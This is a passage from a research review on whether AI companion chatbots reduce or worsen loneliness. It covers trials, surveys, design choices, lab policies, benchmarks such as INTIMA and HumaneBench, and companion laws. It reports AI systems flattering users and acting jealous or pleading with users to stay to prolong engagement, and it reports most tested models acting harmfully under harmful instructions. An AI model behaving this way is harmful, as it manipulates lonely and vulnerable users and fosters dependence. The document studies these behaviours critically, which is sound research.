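In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the most direct test of a commercial companion, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. However, a simple comparison of two groups of about 90 people can reliably detect only effects of at least roughly 0.4 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as those De Freitas's team found.

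Some participants thought that Replika had affected their social lives. People who wanted more company tended to see Replika as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships. The researchers measured the size of this impact, but not whether it was helpful or harmful, so someone who felt that Replika had greatly improved her marriage would have scored the same as someone who felt it had greatly damaged hers.

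*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) studied 296 first-semester university students who, for two weeks, texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam was no more effective at reducing loneliness than writing in the journal.

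The comparison may have favoured the human peers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Unlike a chatbot, a fellow student can also introduce someone to other people, which is especially valuable in the first weeks of university but may matter less to a 50-year-old with settled friendships.

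*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. They found no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Participants who voluntarily used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, but this is only a correlation because they chose how long to talk. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

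A much larger French trial did have such a comparison. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, reduced life satisfaction and led people to eat more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that those in the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family.

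This trial is the strongest experimental evidence that personal conversations with AI can displace human contact. But in a trial this large, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so the effects could be real but very small. The control group also had no equivalent task, and going over one's problems every day might lower anyone's mood, whether they did it with an AI model or in a diary. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may in some cases prolong rumination and leave people slightly less inclined to go out. A comparison with daily journaling would help show how much of the effect was due to the AI.

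### A year on Character.AI

No trial has assigned people to use a companion for a year, so evidence over that period comes from surveys. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured engagement in three ways. Interaction intensity combined daily chatting time with answers to questions such as whether chatbots were part of the person's routine. Companionship use was how much people treated the chatbots as social companions, and self-disclosure was how comfortable they felt confiding in them.

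Intensive users tended to still be intensive users a year later. They were also more likely to use chatbots for companionship and confide in them, even after allowing for how much they had done so before. This suggests that people who start using chatbots for entertainment can come to use them for companionship. But about a quarter of those who took the follow-up survey had stopped using chatbots altogether.

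In the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots reported spending less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Well-being was the average of answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and social support. The figures below are in standard deviations. The middle column shows the link between engagement and in-person time multiplied by the link between in-person time and well-being (about 0.14 to 0.15).

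| Engagement at the second survey | Link with in-person time | Link with well-being through in-person time | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

These associations are small. If two users were picked at random, the more intensive chatbot user would have spent less time with people in about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link to well-being through in-person time is even smaller. A user whose intensity was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.03 points lower by that route on the seven-point well-being scale, where the published scores imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A small average could still hide large effects on a few people, but the study doesn't show that it does.

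In the paper's table, in-person time accounts for only about a third of the association between engagement and well-being, and the remaining link is larger than the explained part in every row. This does not support the abstract's claim that the links were "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". The remaining links were not statistically significant, but that does not mean they are zero. When the researchers left out people who had stopped using chatbots, the remaining links for intensity and self-disclosure were significant.

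### Dropout and timing

Almost 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey. Much of this loss probably had nothing to do with chatbots, since about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website where Zhang and colleagues had recruited them. But the people who returned had used chatbots less intensively, had lower well-being at the start, and were more likely to be single.

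Dropout like this can create or hide an association. If happy heavy users were especially likely to drop out, the heavy users who remained would be unhappier on average than heavy users as a whole. The researchers estimated each person's chance of returning and adjusted their results for it. This helps with differences they measured but cannot reliably correct for others, such as a demanding new job that led someone to leave Prolific.

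A bigger problem is that the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. They also measured engagement and well-being at the same time as in-person time. A user who moved to a new city between the surveys might see fewer people, feel worse and start chatting more. Her answers would fit the displacement account even though the chatbot did not cause her to see fewer people or feel worse.

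The study accounts for well-being a year earlier, which makes it stronger than a single survey, but it cannot rule out the effects of events in between. Engagement at the start did not predict later well-being once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current engagement. When they replaced current engagement with a blend of the two surveys' measures, the association with well-being remained negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier measure. The same result would appear if people chat more when they are already feeling low.

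### Self-disclosure and small social networks

The same research team published a related paper in Nature Human Behaviour, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). The abstract of its preprint, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), describes a survey of 1,131 American Character.AI users, 237 of whom also shared their chats. These chats contained 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions, or about 100 per session. The team's two studies both draw on American users of the same app, so they may share participants and shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

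People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. Those who gave that reason scored 0.48 lower on the study's measure of well-being (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). The association was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively and among those who disclosed a lot about themselves.

Confiding in a friend usually brings people closer, but a chatbot cannot confide anything real in return or help in person. This may explain the result for self-disclosure. Another possible explanation is that people in distress have more to confide. Someone going through a divorce may tell a companion far more than she would have a year earlier, and her well-being would be lower even if the companion helped. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

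### Displacement and reverse causation

Loneliness probably leads people to AI companions. De Freitas and colleagues analysed app-store reviews and found that 19.5% of Replika's reviewers mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Guingrich and Graziano cite supporting evidence from an experiment in which people who were told they were likely to end up alone then attributed more of a mind to AI agents.

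Companion apps could still displace time with other people, because loneliness and companion use could reinforce each other. A student with few friends might download a companion app, turn down invitations because she already has company in the evenings, and have even fewer friends by summer.

Repeated surveys can show whether a change in chatbot use or a change in loneliness tends to come first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted increased chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The results fit a vicious circle,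 but each half depends on a different measure. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. An event such as a break-up could also increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

Randomly assigning people to start using a chatbot, as in the French trial, deals with this problem because lonely people are equally likely to end up in either group. But many participants would never have chosen to confide in an AI. The title of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which describes another 28-day trial, suggests that willing users benefit more. If so, trials that assign people to use a chatbot will underestimate how much it helps those who want one.

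Taking AI away from existing users avoids that difficulty. Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in another. They found that the longer block reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the shorter one, and that the two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants in the two-week group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Asking one's mother for a recipe can lead to a conversation, so an assistant may displace human contact even if nobody uses it for company.

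The reduction in loneliness did not depend on how much time people normally spent on AI each day. This counts against the simplest version of displacement, in which each minute with AI replaces a minute with people, because the heaviest users would then have gained the most. The reduction was greater among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer. But participants knew which group they were in and may have made a special effort to see people. Dropout was also higher in the one-day group, with 74% completing the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group.

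A similar trial with Replika or Character.AI users, instead of people who mostly use ChatGPT for productivity, would be the best test of whether companion apps replace time with other people. It would need to last longer than two weeks, because users who lose a companion may miss it and feel lonelier before they start seeing other people more often.

### Who seems to benefit or suffer most

Lonely people may get the most relief from a conversation but also face the greatest risk from regular use. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a summary of a seminar De Freitas gave, reports that daily chats with a caring chatbot worked better for lonelier people, although the relief was temporary. Lonelier people may have benefited more partly because they had more room to improve, and because unusually high loneliness scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway.

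Over longer periods, the people who look worst off have few friends, use chatbots mainly for company, and confide in them a great deal. There is fairly good evidence that these people are worse off, but weak evidence that chatbots are the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of sycophantic chatbots, for example, found no extra risk for people with weaker social networks.

Older people who live alone might benefit more than students surrounded by potential friends. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. But a fall in loneliness over time is weak evidence without a comparison group, because people in De Freitas's week-long experiment who only answered a short daily survey also became less lonely.

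### Companion use and companion design

Most of these studies measure how much people use chatbots, not how the chatbots behave. Zhang and colleagues did not record whether a character pushed for romance, always agreed with the user or complained about the user's friends. Their results could mean that manipulative companions harm some users and don't affect the rest, or that any absorbing pastime has similar effects. The studies therefore cannot show on their own that escalating intimacy, constant agreement or rewards for time spent alone cause harm.

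A few experiments have varied the design, with mixed results. De Freitas's team found that a caring manner temporarily relieved loneliness, and the MIT and OpenAI trial found no significant difference between an engaging voice and a neutral one. In the trials by Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues, neither warmth nor sycophancy improved emotional well-being over several weeks. None of these trials tested jealous notifications, relationship levels or pleas to stay.

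A company could test such features by randomly turning off notifications in which the companion acts jealous for half of its consenting users, leaving everything else the same. It could then ask both groups each evening how long they had spent with other people. If the group without the notifications spent more time with others over the next few months, the difference would be due to the notifications and not to how lonely the users had been when they downloaded the app.

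## Designs that encourage relationships with other people

A companion app designed to improve users' relationships with other people would differ from one designed to prolong conversations. The table compares six design choices. Companion apps already use most of those in the middle column. The right-hand column combines researchers' proposals with features that a few products offer.

| Decision | Aiming at longer use | Aiming at relationships with other people |
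|---|---|---|
| Success measure | Messages, minutes or day-30 retention | Whether users did what they came to do, and whether they see more of other people |
| Pace of intimacy | The companion keeps raising it | The companion matches the user, and backs off when the user does |
| Disagreement | The companion takes the user's side, or starts quarrels that only more chatting will end | The companion questions a one-sided story, then lets the subject go |
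| Notifications | "I miss you", after several days of silence | "How was dinner with your sister?", if the user has agreed to reminders |
| News of a friend | The companion acts jealous or turns the talk back to itself | The companion takes an interest and helps the user keep the plan |
| Goodbye | "Before you go, one more thing" | "Goodnight" |

Real products mix the two kinds of design. Replika rewards daily use but also advertises that it nudges users to reconnect with friends. Some choices in the right-hand column could increase use, since a user may come back to tell the companion how dinner with a friend went. The two aims conflict most clearly when the user would be better off doing something other than chatting.

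### Two replies to a nervous student

Suppose a student tells her AI companion that classmates have invited her out, but she is nervous and may not go.

The companion might reply, "Groups like that can be so draining. What are you most afraid will happen? I'm here all night if you'd rather stay in." This sounds kind and doesn't criticise her classmates. She describes her fears, the companion sympathises with each one, and after eight messages it is too late for her to go.

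The companion could also reply, "It makes sense to be nervous. You could go for an hour and sit with whoever you know best. What could you ask them about?" The user writes that she will ask about the coursework. The companion says that's a good idea and tells her to have fun, and she leaves.

| Measure | Reply that keeps her chatting | Reply that helps her go |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | 12 messages | 5 messages |
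| Label under Chai's method, with K = 2 | Success | Failure |
| Time with classmates that evening | None | An hour or more |
| Active on day 30 | Unknown | Unknown |

A company that trained for conversation length would favour the first reply, even if all its employees hoped she would go out. Training for retention could favour either reply, because if she went out, she might return the next day to describe the evening, or she might make friends and forget about the app.

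Rewarding companions for short conversations would not solve the problem, because long ones can be useful too. A girl deciding whether to join her classmates might want to rehearse for ten messages before she leaves. Meta's assistant, which learned from heart reactions, sometimes said goodbye to people who had not finished talking. If one of the classmates had been bullying the girl, telling her to go would be bad advice, so the companion might need to ask a question first. To find out which reply was better, the company would have to ask her later whether she went and whether she was glad.

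Asking the student who stayed in how lonely she felt would not be enough, because she may have had a pleasant evening. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which proposes measures of human flourishing as success criteria for AI, points out that people can see less of others without feeling lonely in the short term, and still become worse at connecting with them.

### Flourish and its trial

Flourish is a well-being app from Flourish Science, a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public benefit alongside profit, but the company can still set retention targets. Flourish is a borderline companion app because it mainly offers help with stress and habits. But it has a persistent character called Sunnie, which the company describes on the App Store as a "mental health companion" that gets to know the user over time.

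*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. A session begins with a question about the user's mood and a short conversation with Sunnie. Sunnie then suggests an activity, which may be a breathing exercise or something involving another person, such as complimenting someone. If a user reports good news, Sunnie may encourage them to share it with others. One of the company's four design principles is that the app should be "real-life-focused", which means encouraging connections with people and communities and not only with AI. Users can also share activities with human "Flourish buddies".

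Flourish nevertheless uses some of the same tools as Replika, including badges, streaks and opt-in daily reminders. Users can earn badges for activities and journal entries as well as for chats, so the rewards do not depend entirely on talking to Sunnie, but they do not require seeing other people either. Flourish also adjusts Sunnie's style to each user, partly based on how that user rates conversations. The company does not train the underlying language models on user data, but ratings can make a chatbot more flattering even when they only change its style.

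Cachia and her co-authors tested Flourish on 486 students at three American institutions in autumn 2024. They randomly assigned the students to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. Both groups became less lonely over the term, and the Flourish group improved slightly faster. On a three-question loneliness scale, the difference between the groups grew by 0.05 points every two weeks, or about 0.15 points over the trial. Students with the app also gained more of a sense of belonging on campus. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

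The effects on loneliness and belonging were small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04 and 0.03). The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, so either effect could be a chance result. Students on the waiting list received nothing in place of the app, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention or from expecting to feel better. The researchers suspect that Sunnie's suggestions for contacting people helped, but they did not measure how much time students spent with others. When they later asked students about their experience with the app, 10% mentioned a social benefit unprompted.

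Students typically used Flourish for about 5 to 20 minutes a week, so whatever benefit they got from it took little time. The average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on the app. This comparison is rough because the students were earning course credit, while OpenCharacter's users had sought it out.

The research is not independent of the company. Two of its authors work for Flourish Science and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. De Freitas also led the audit of farewells in which Flourish was the only app with no manipulative replies.

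A larger trial could help separate Sunnie's effect from the effect of human company. A listing on Veeva, a site that publishes details of clinical trials, describes a plan to assign about 2,500 students to Flourish alone, Flourish with a human buddy, or a waiting list. Three equal groups of about 830 would be enough to detect differences of roughly 0.14 standard deviations if nobody drops out. The listing mentions surveys of well-being, but unless they include a question about time spent with people other than the buddy, the trial still won't show whether the app leads to more human contact.

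### What AI laboratories promise and what their models do

Policies at the large AI labs matter here because most people who seek company from AI do not use a companion app. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. Of these, 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used AI designed for companionship.

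OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. It said it cared less about time spent than about whether people left having done what they came for. This stated aim is close to the success measure in the right-hand column of the table, but OpenAI gave no figures in the announcement on whether people who saw a reminder stopped.

OpenAI has also tested its models for "emotional reliance". According to a definition quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the test checks that a model's replies do not break OpenAI's policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 complied in 97% of a set of difficult conversations, up from 50% for the previous version. This is evidence about behaviour and not just policy, but OpenAI wrote the policy, chose the conversations and used an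 automatic grader. A model could also pass by avoiding forbidden replies, without helping users to spend time with friends.

The company's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, lists human agency and care among five central values. It leaves more to the model's judgement than earlier versions did. That may suit a case like the nervous student's, where a fixed rule could give the wrong answer. But outsiders will find it harder to check whether a model is caring than whether it followed a specific instruction.

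Anthropic's equivalent is a "constitution", which it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. The constitution says Claude should not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest, though reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. It may give emotional support, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

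A policy like this may improve a model without fully determining its behaviour. Claude was still sycophantic in a quarter of the relationship conversations that Anthropic studied, and OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update despite guidelines against flattery. Kirk and her co-authors graded 100 models and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on their scale between 2023 and 2025. Those figures end before the newest policies, so they show where the industry was heading but not how its latest models behave.

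### Proposed remedies

Hiniker and colleagues propose five remedies that designers could adopt or governments could enforce against relationship-based deceptive patterns. The most far-reaching is that companies should never optimise for engagement or attachment. They argue that a company that rewards a system for time spent and return visits will also reward clinginess, false intimacy and manufactured quarrels.

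A ban on particular metrics would be easy to get around. MiniMax's test of role-play quality correlates closely with engagement, so a company could improve its engagement figures while training only for role-play quality. A ban would also need to allow some measurement, because a company that never looked at how long people stayed could not tell that some of them were chatting until four in the morning. A better rule would let companies collect such figures but forbid them to choose a model because it scored higher on them. To enforce this, a regulator would need access to training objectives and product tests.

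Another proposal is that companies should design for attachment only when it serves a specific goal of the user's. Hiniker and her co-authors give the example of a therapy chatbot, which may work better if the user feels a connection with it. The nervous student's goal could be to accept one invitation a month, and she and the company could both see whether she was meeting it. The rule is harder to apply when the user's goal is the relationship itself. A widower who says he wants someone to talk to in the evenings has a clear goal, and attachment to a companion would serve it.

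They also want chatbots to routinely guide users back to other people, for instance by helping someone see a friend's point of view or write a difficult message more sensitively. A chatbot can do this in an ordinary conversation, without lecturing the user about the value of friendship.

Their most unusual idea is a "hive mind", in which a team of chatbots serves each user so that the user doesn't become attached to a single character. The idea came from users who said that a model update had made their companion feel like a stranger. With a team, users would expect such changes from the start and avoid the distress of losing one partner. But having several characters would not necessarily lead people to use the app less, since a user who tires of one can move on to another, as on HiWaifu.

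The remaining proposal is to test companions regularly against benchmarks based on research into manipulation and insecure attachment between people. Chen and Hiniker draw on the same research when they recommend that companions behave like partners in healthy relationships. They point out that loving partners do not end every turn with a question and leave each other room for a life outside the relationship.

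The September 2026 Stanford report by Linthicum and others recommends that companions serve as practice for human relationships, not as replacements for them. It grew out of a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, with participants from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI. The report asks academics for long-term studies and shared benchmarks. It asks companies to build safeguards, resist incentives to maximise engagement and give academics access to real usage data. That access could make a large difference, because much of the evidence on companions comes from small interview studies, simulated users and volunteers' chat logs.

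Whether an app helps users practise for relationships with other people or replaces those relationships depends on what users do afterwards. If someone rehearses an apology to a friend every night for a month but never rings the friend, the app has become a replacement. For the first few days, that person's chat logs may look the same as those of someone who goes on to apologise.

### Benchmarks of companion behaviour

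Three public benchmarks test some of the behaviour these proposals call for. INTIMA comes from Kaffee and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face. HumaneBench comes from Building Humane Technology, which Built In describes as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) describe the newest, ImpactBench, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*.

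| | INTIMA | HumaneBench | ImpactBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | August 2025 | Late 2025 | October 2026 |
| Test material | 368 single messages | 800 scenarios | 48,540 six-turn conversations |
| Models tested | 4 | 15 | 10 |
| Scoring | Low, medium or high on each trait | From −1 to 1 on eight principles | Pass or fail on 809 behaviours |

The researchers based INTIMA's messages on 53 detailed Reddit accounts of relationships with chatbots. They identified recurring themes, such as loneliness and naming the chatbot, and had language models write messages on each one. Another model, Qwen-3, then rated chatbots' replies to these messages. Four traits count as reinforcing companionship: excessive agreement, human-like claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the chatbot as better than people. Four count as maintaining boundaries: pointing the user to other people, recommending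 professionals, explaining the limits of software, and declining a human role.

In one test, a user told each model that it was the only one who truly understood them. Google's Gemma-3 replied that this "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)" and asked what else was on the user's mind. Claude Sonnet 4 said it was glad to help and encouraged the user to nurture their human relationships too. OpenAI's o3-mini said that it was there at any time, but also that the user deserved care from the people around them, so a single reply can score as encouraging both attachment to the model and relationships with other people.

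Gemma-3 reinforced companionship most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claude was the most likely to point users who expressed love or friendship towards other people, but it and Gemma-3 were the least likely to set boundaries with users who disclosed a vulnerability such as grief or anxiety. Kaffee and her co-authors conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users are most vulnerable. Claude's results fit this conclusion better than those of o3-mini, which set more boundaries with vulnerable users. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

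HumaneBench tests whether instructions change how a model treats users, which is relevant to companion apps because their developers write their own instructions. xAI, for example, told Ani to be jealous and codependent. The benchmark put each model through the same scenarios under ordinary conditions, with instructions to put human well-being first, and with instructions to disregard it. According to ForkLog, scores rose by an average of 16% with the helpful instructions. With the harmful ones, 10 of the 15 models began to act harmfully, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 remained reliably considerate of the user. A good score under ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence that a companion app running on the same model will treat its users well.

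ImpactBench covers a much wider range of topics, including health, learning and legal rights. It tests whether models show 460 desirable behaviours, such as encouraging healthy human relationships, and avoid 349 harmful ones, such as encouraging excessive engagement. The researchers wrote three scenarios for each behaviour and adapted each scenario for a teenager and an adult, which makes 48,540 conversations across ten models. A language model plays the user and tries to provoke a failure. At set points, the simulated user might reject the advice, reveal something important or press harder for a request. Another model decides whether the behaviour occurred.

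The ten models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The simulated users were trying to cause failures, so the second figure does not mean that the models harm users in nearly half of ordinary conversations. In 83.3% of the cases that human experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the automatic judge. That is good for a yes-or-no judgement, where guessing would produce agreement about half the time, but it leaves a fair number of errors. The overall figures also combine very different subjects, so they do not show how well models support friendships. MIT Media Lab, which helped to lead the project, presents the results as "nutrition labels" for each model and publishes the conversations behind them.

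Six turns are still few compared with months of confiding in a companion. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier conversation changes how a model replies. Their simulated users opened up gradually, confided deeply throughout or kept to small talk, then sent the model a message of the same depth. Models often replied differently depending on the history, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view. The difference depended on accumulated deep disclosure rather than any single vulnerable moment, and it lasted for several turns after the user returned to lighter subjects.

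The same researchers compared eight models with people who had volunteered or worked as supporters in a collection of emotional-support conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed from the human supporters most consistently when the person seeking help pulled back rather than opened up. This matters for the advice that companions should match the user's level of intimacy, because a model that responds well when a user opens up may still respond badly when the user pulls back. INTIMA cannot detect this problem because it tests only single messages.

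### Evidence on contact with other people

None of these benchmarks measures what happens in users' lives. A model could pass every test with replies like "have you thought about calling a friend?" even if users never call one.

The evidence from trials is also indirect. Flourish's trial did not measure contact with other people, and Zhao and colleagues tested removing AI assistants, not redesigning them. In Ibrahim's three-week trial, people who used the neutral chatbot were more satisfied with their social contact than those who used the sycophantic one, but did not spend more time with others. A companion could encourage human contact in every conversation without increasing it.

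A suitable trial would randomly assign half of a companion app's existing users to a version that supports their plans with other people, then compare how much time the two groups spend with others. Both versions would have the same warmth and memory. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. A company with millions of users could run a study of that size more easily than a university could.

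### Rejection, paternalism and people with nobody to call

Someone who has just said that only their companion understands them may hear "talk to your friends" as a rejection, or as a sign that they said something wrong. In Kirk's trial, people felt considerably less connected to and understood by models that avoided forming a relationship. However, those models were designed to be cold, so the result does not show how people react to a warm companion that also asks about their friends.

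The wording and timing of these suggestions probably affect whether they feel like rejection. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which proposes ways to end relationships with companions safely, recommends that an app point out what users already do well socially instead of treating them as lacking skills. For the nervous student, this could mean reminding her that she enjoyed working with one of these classmates last month. The companion could also listen first and make the suggestion later, and stop if she said she wasn't interested. A company could measure whether its suggestions feel like rejection by asking users and by checking whether they confide less afterwards.

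Adults may also object that a software company shouldn't try to influence whom they spend time with. Participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about where protection becomes paternalism, including how much emotional intimacy a companion should be allowed to foster. The objection is strongest when a companion keeps steering a contented user towards a social life they don't want. It is much weaker when the companion accepts a goodbye or supports a plan the user has already made, because it is following the user's choice. Letting users turn suggestions off would meet part of the objection, although the most dependent users might be the first to do so.

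Telling users to reach out to other people will do little for those who have nobody to call, such as a transgender teenager in a hostile town or a housebound person who has outlived their friends. *"Death" of a Chatbot* warns that if an app helps a user to leave but not to find human company, the user may move to another AI companion. It argues that a companion should be a temporary bridge to other people and help users build the ability to form relationships.

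To connect isolated users with other people, an app might suggest a club, a support group or a volunteer who visits, but it would need accurate local information to do so. An app can also supply a human contact itself, as Flourish does with its buddies, though a stranger on an app may not become a friend. Even with no human company to suggest, an app can avoid expressing jealousy or pleading with users to stay, since such behaviour may harm isolated users most.

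### Paying for lower use

A company can probably afford to take the first steps away from maximising the time users spend in its app. Chai's 30-day test suggests that accepting somewhat shorter conversations can improve retention, and shorter conversations save a subscription app money.

A company earns less from subscriptions when it helps people need its app less. Flourish lists several subscriptions, including one at $12.99 a month. A user who makes friends and cancels after three months has paid about $39, while one who stays for 20 months has paid about $260. Annual plans weaken the link between use and revenue, because someone who buys Flourish's $95.99 plan and stops after four months has already paid for the year, but the company still has a reason to want them to renew.

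Payment from someone other than the user could change the incentive further. Flourish Science works with universities, healthcare organisations and employers. If a university pays a fixed fee for all its students, the company loses no revenue when one of them spends the evening with classmates instead of Sunnie. If the university decides whether to renew based on students' sense of belonging, the company gains by helping them go out, but if it looks at how many students opened the app each week, the company has the same reason as any other to send reminders and reward streaks.

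## Laws on companion design

Lawmakers have mostly regulated what companies must tell users of companion apps. Rules on how a companion behaves came later and mainly protect children. The table shows the state of the law on 5 December 2026.

| Law | In force | Main rules for companions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Manipulation ban since February 2025, disclosure from August 2026 | No manipulative techniques that cause significant harm; users must know they are dealing with AI |
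| New York's companion law | Since November 2025 | Disclosure to all users; a procedure for suicidal users |
| California SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure to users who might be misled; break reminders for known minors; a procedure for suicidal users |
| China's Interim Measures | Since 15 July 2026 | Design requirements; limits on content for minors |
| Washington HB 2225 and Oregon SB 1546 | From 1 January 2027 | Disclosure; limits on manipulative engagement of minors |
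| California SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026, normally effective the following January | Age checks, or children's protections for everyone |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. This definition depends on a system's capabilities rather than its marketing, so ChatGPT may qualify although it is not a companion app. New York's law, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists among the first of its kind, defines companions partly by whether they ask unprompted emotional questions. China's rules cover systems that simulate human personality in "continuous emotional interactions", according to Macau Post Daily's *China regulates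 AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

### Disclosure and breaks

Under SB 243, a company must say that its companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. New York requires a notice regardless of what the user believes. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

These notices do little to address the three-part pattern. A companion can identify itself as software, then declare its love and complain about the user's boyfriend. Most users of companion apps already know that they are talking to software, and people who knew that Jessie was an AI still felt less lonely after talking to it. A notice may matter more when a companion claims to be real. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225*, an amended version of that state's bill, also covers output that "refutes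 or conflicts" with the disclosure.

Break reminders relate to the third part of the pattern, time alone with the companion. SB 243 requires one at least every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors. New York requires companies to notify users of any age every three hours that the companion is not human, but the notice need not suggest a break.

Only the top 1% of OpenCharacter users spent as long as three hours on the platform in a day, and not necessarily in one sitting, so a reminder at three hours would miss almost everyone, including people who lose sleep because they chat for an hour every night. Microsoft's timeout for XiaoIce came after 30 minutes. A reminder also doesn't stop the companion from asking the user to stay. California's newer laws go further by limiting chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens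 from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

### Rewards and manipulative engagement

California nearly passed a much broader rule in 2025. In July, the bill SB 243 would still have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis, *SB 243* (2025), that this would cover unprompted messages such as "I miss you".

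A later analysis by the California Legislature still listed the clause limiting unpredictable rewards. The Legislature's analysis of the 4 September version, *SB 243* (2025), does not include it, and neither does the law, so legislators dropped the clause, probably in the September amendments. The September analysis lists other changes that reduced support for the bill, such as replacing outside audits with self-reporting, but not this one. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support over four changes and did not mention the rewards clause either.

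The clause's limit on unpredictable rewards was too narrow to cover Replika's levels and weekly gift, which arrive on a known schedule. Its limit on encouraging engagement was too broad. It could have covered all of Replika's rewards, but also a companion that asks how the user's day was. Companies would have struggled to tell which questions were lawful.

Washington's law is more specific. The amended bill requires companies to "implement reasonable measures to prohibit the use of manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, and defines these as techniques that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". National Law Review notes that the bill's examples include prompting a child to come back for support and praising the child excessively. The general definition covers escalating intimacy, the first part of the pattern. Excessive praise belongs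 to the second part, and prompts to return belong to the third.

Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, reports that Oregon also restricts these techniques but SB 243 does not. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for both the Washington and Oregon laws.

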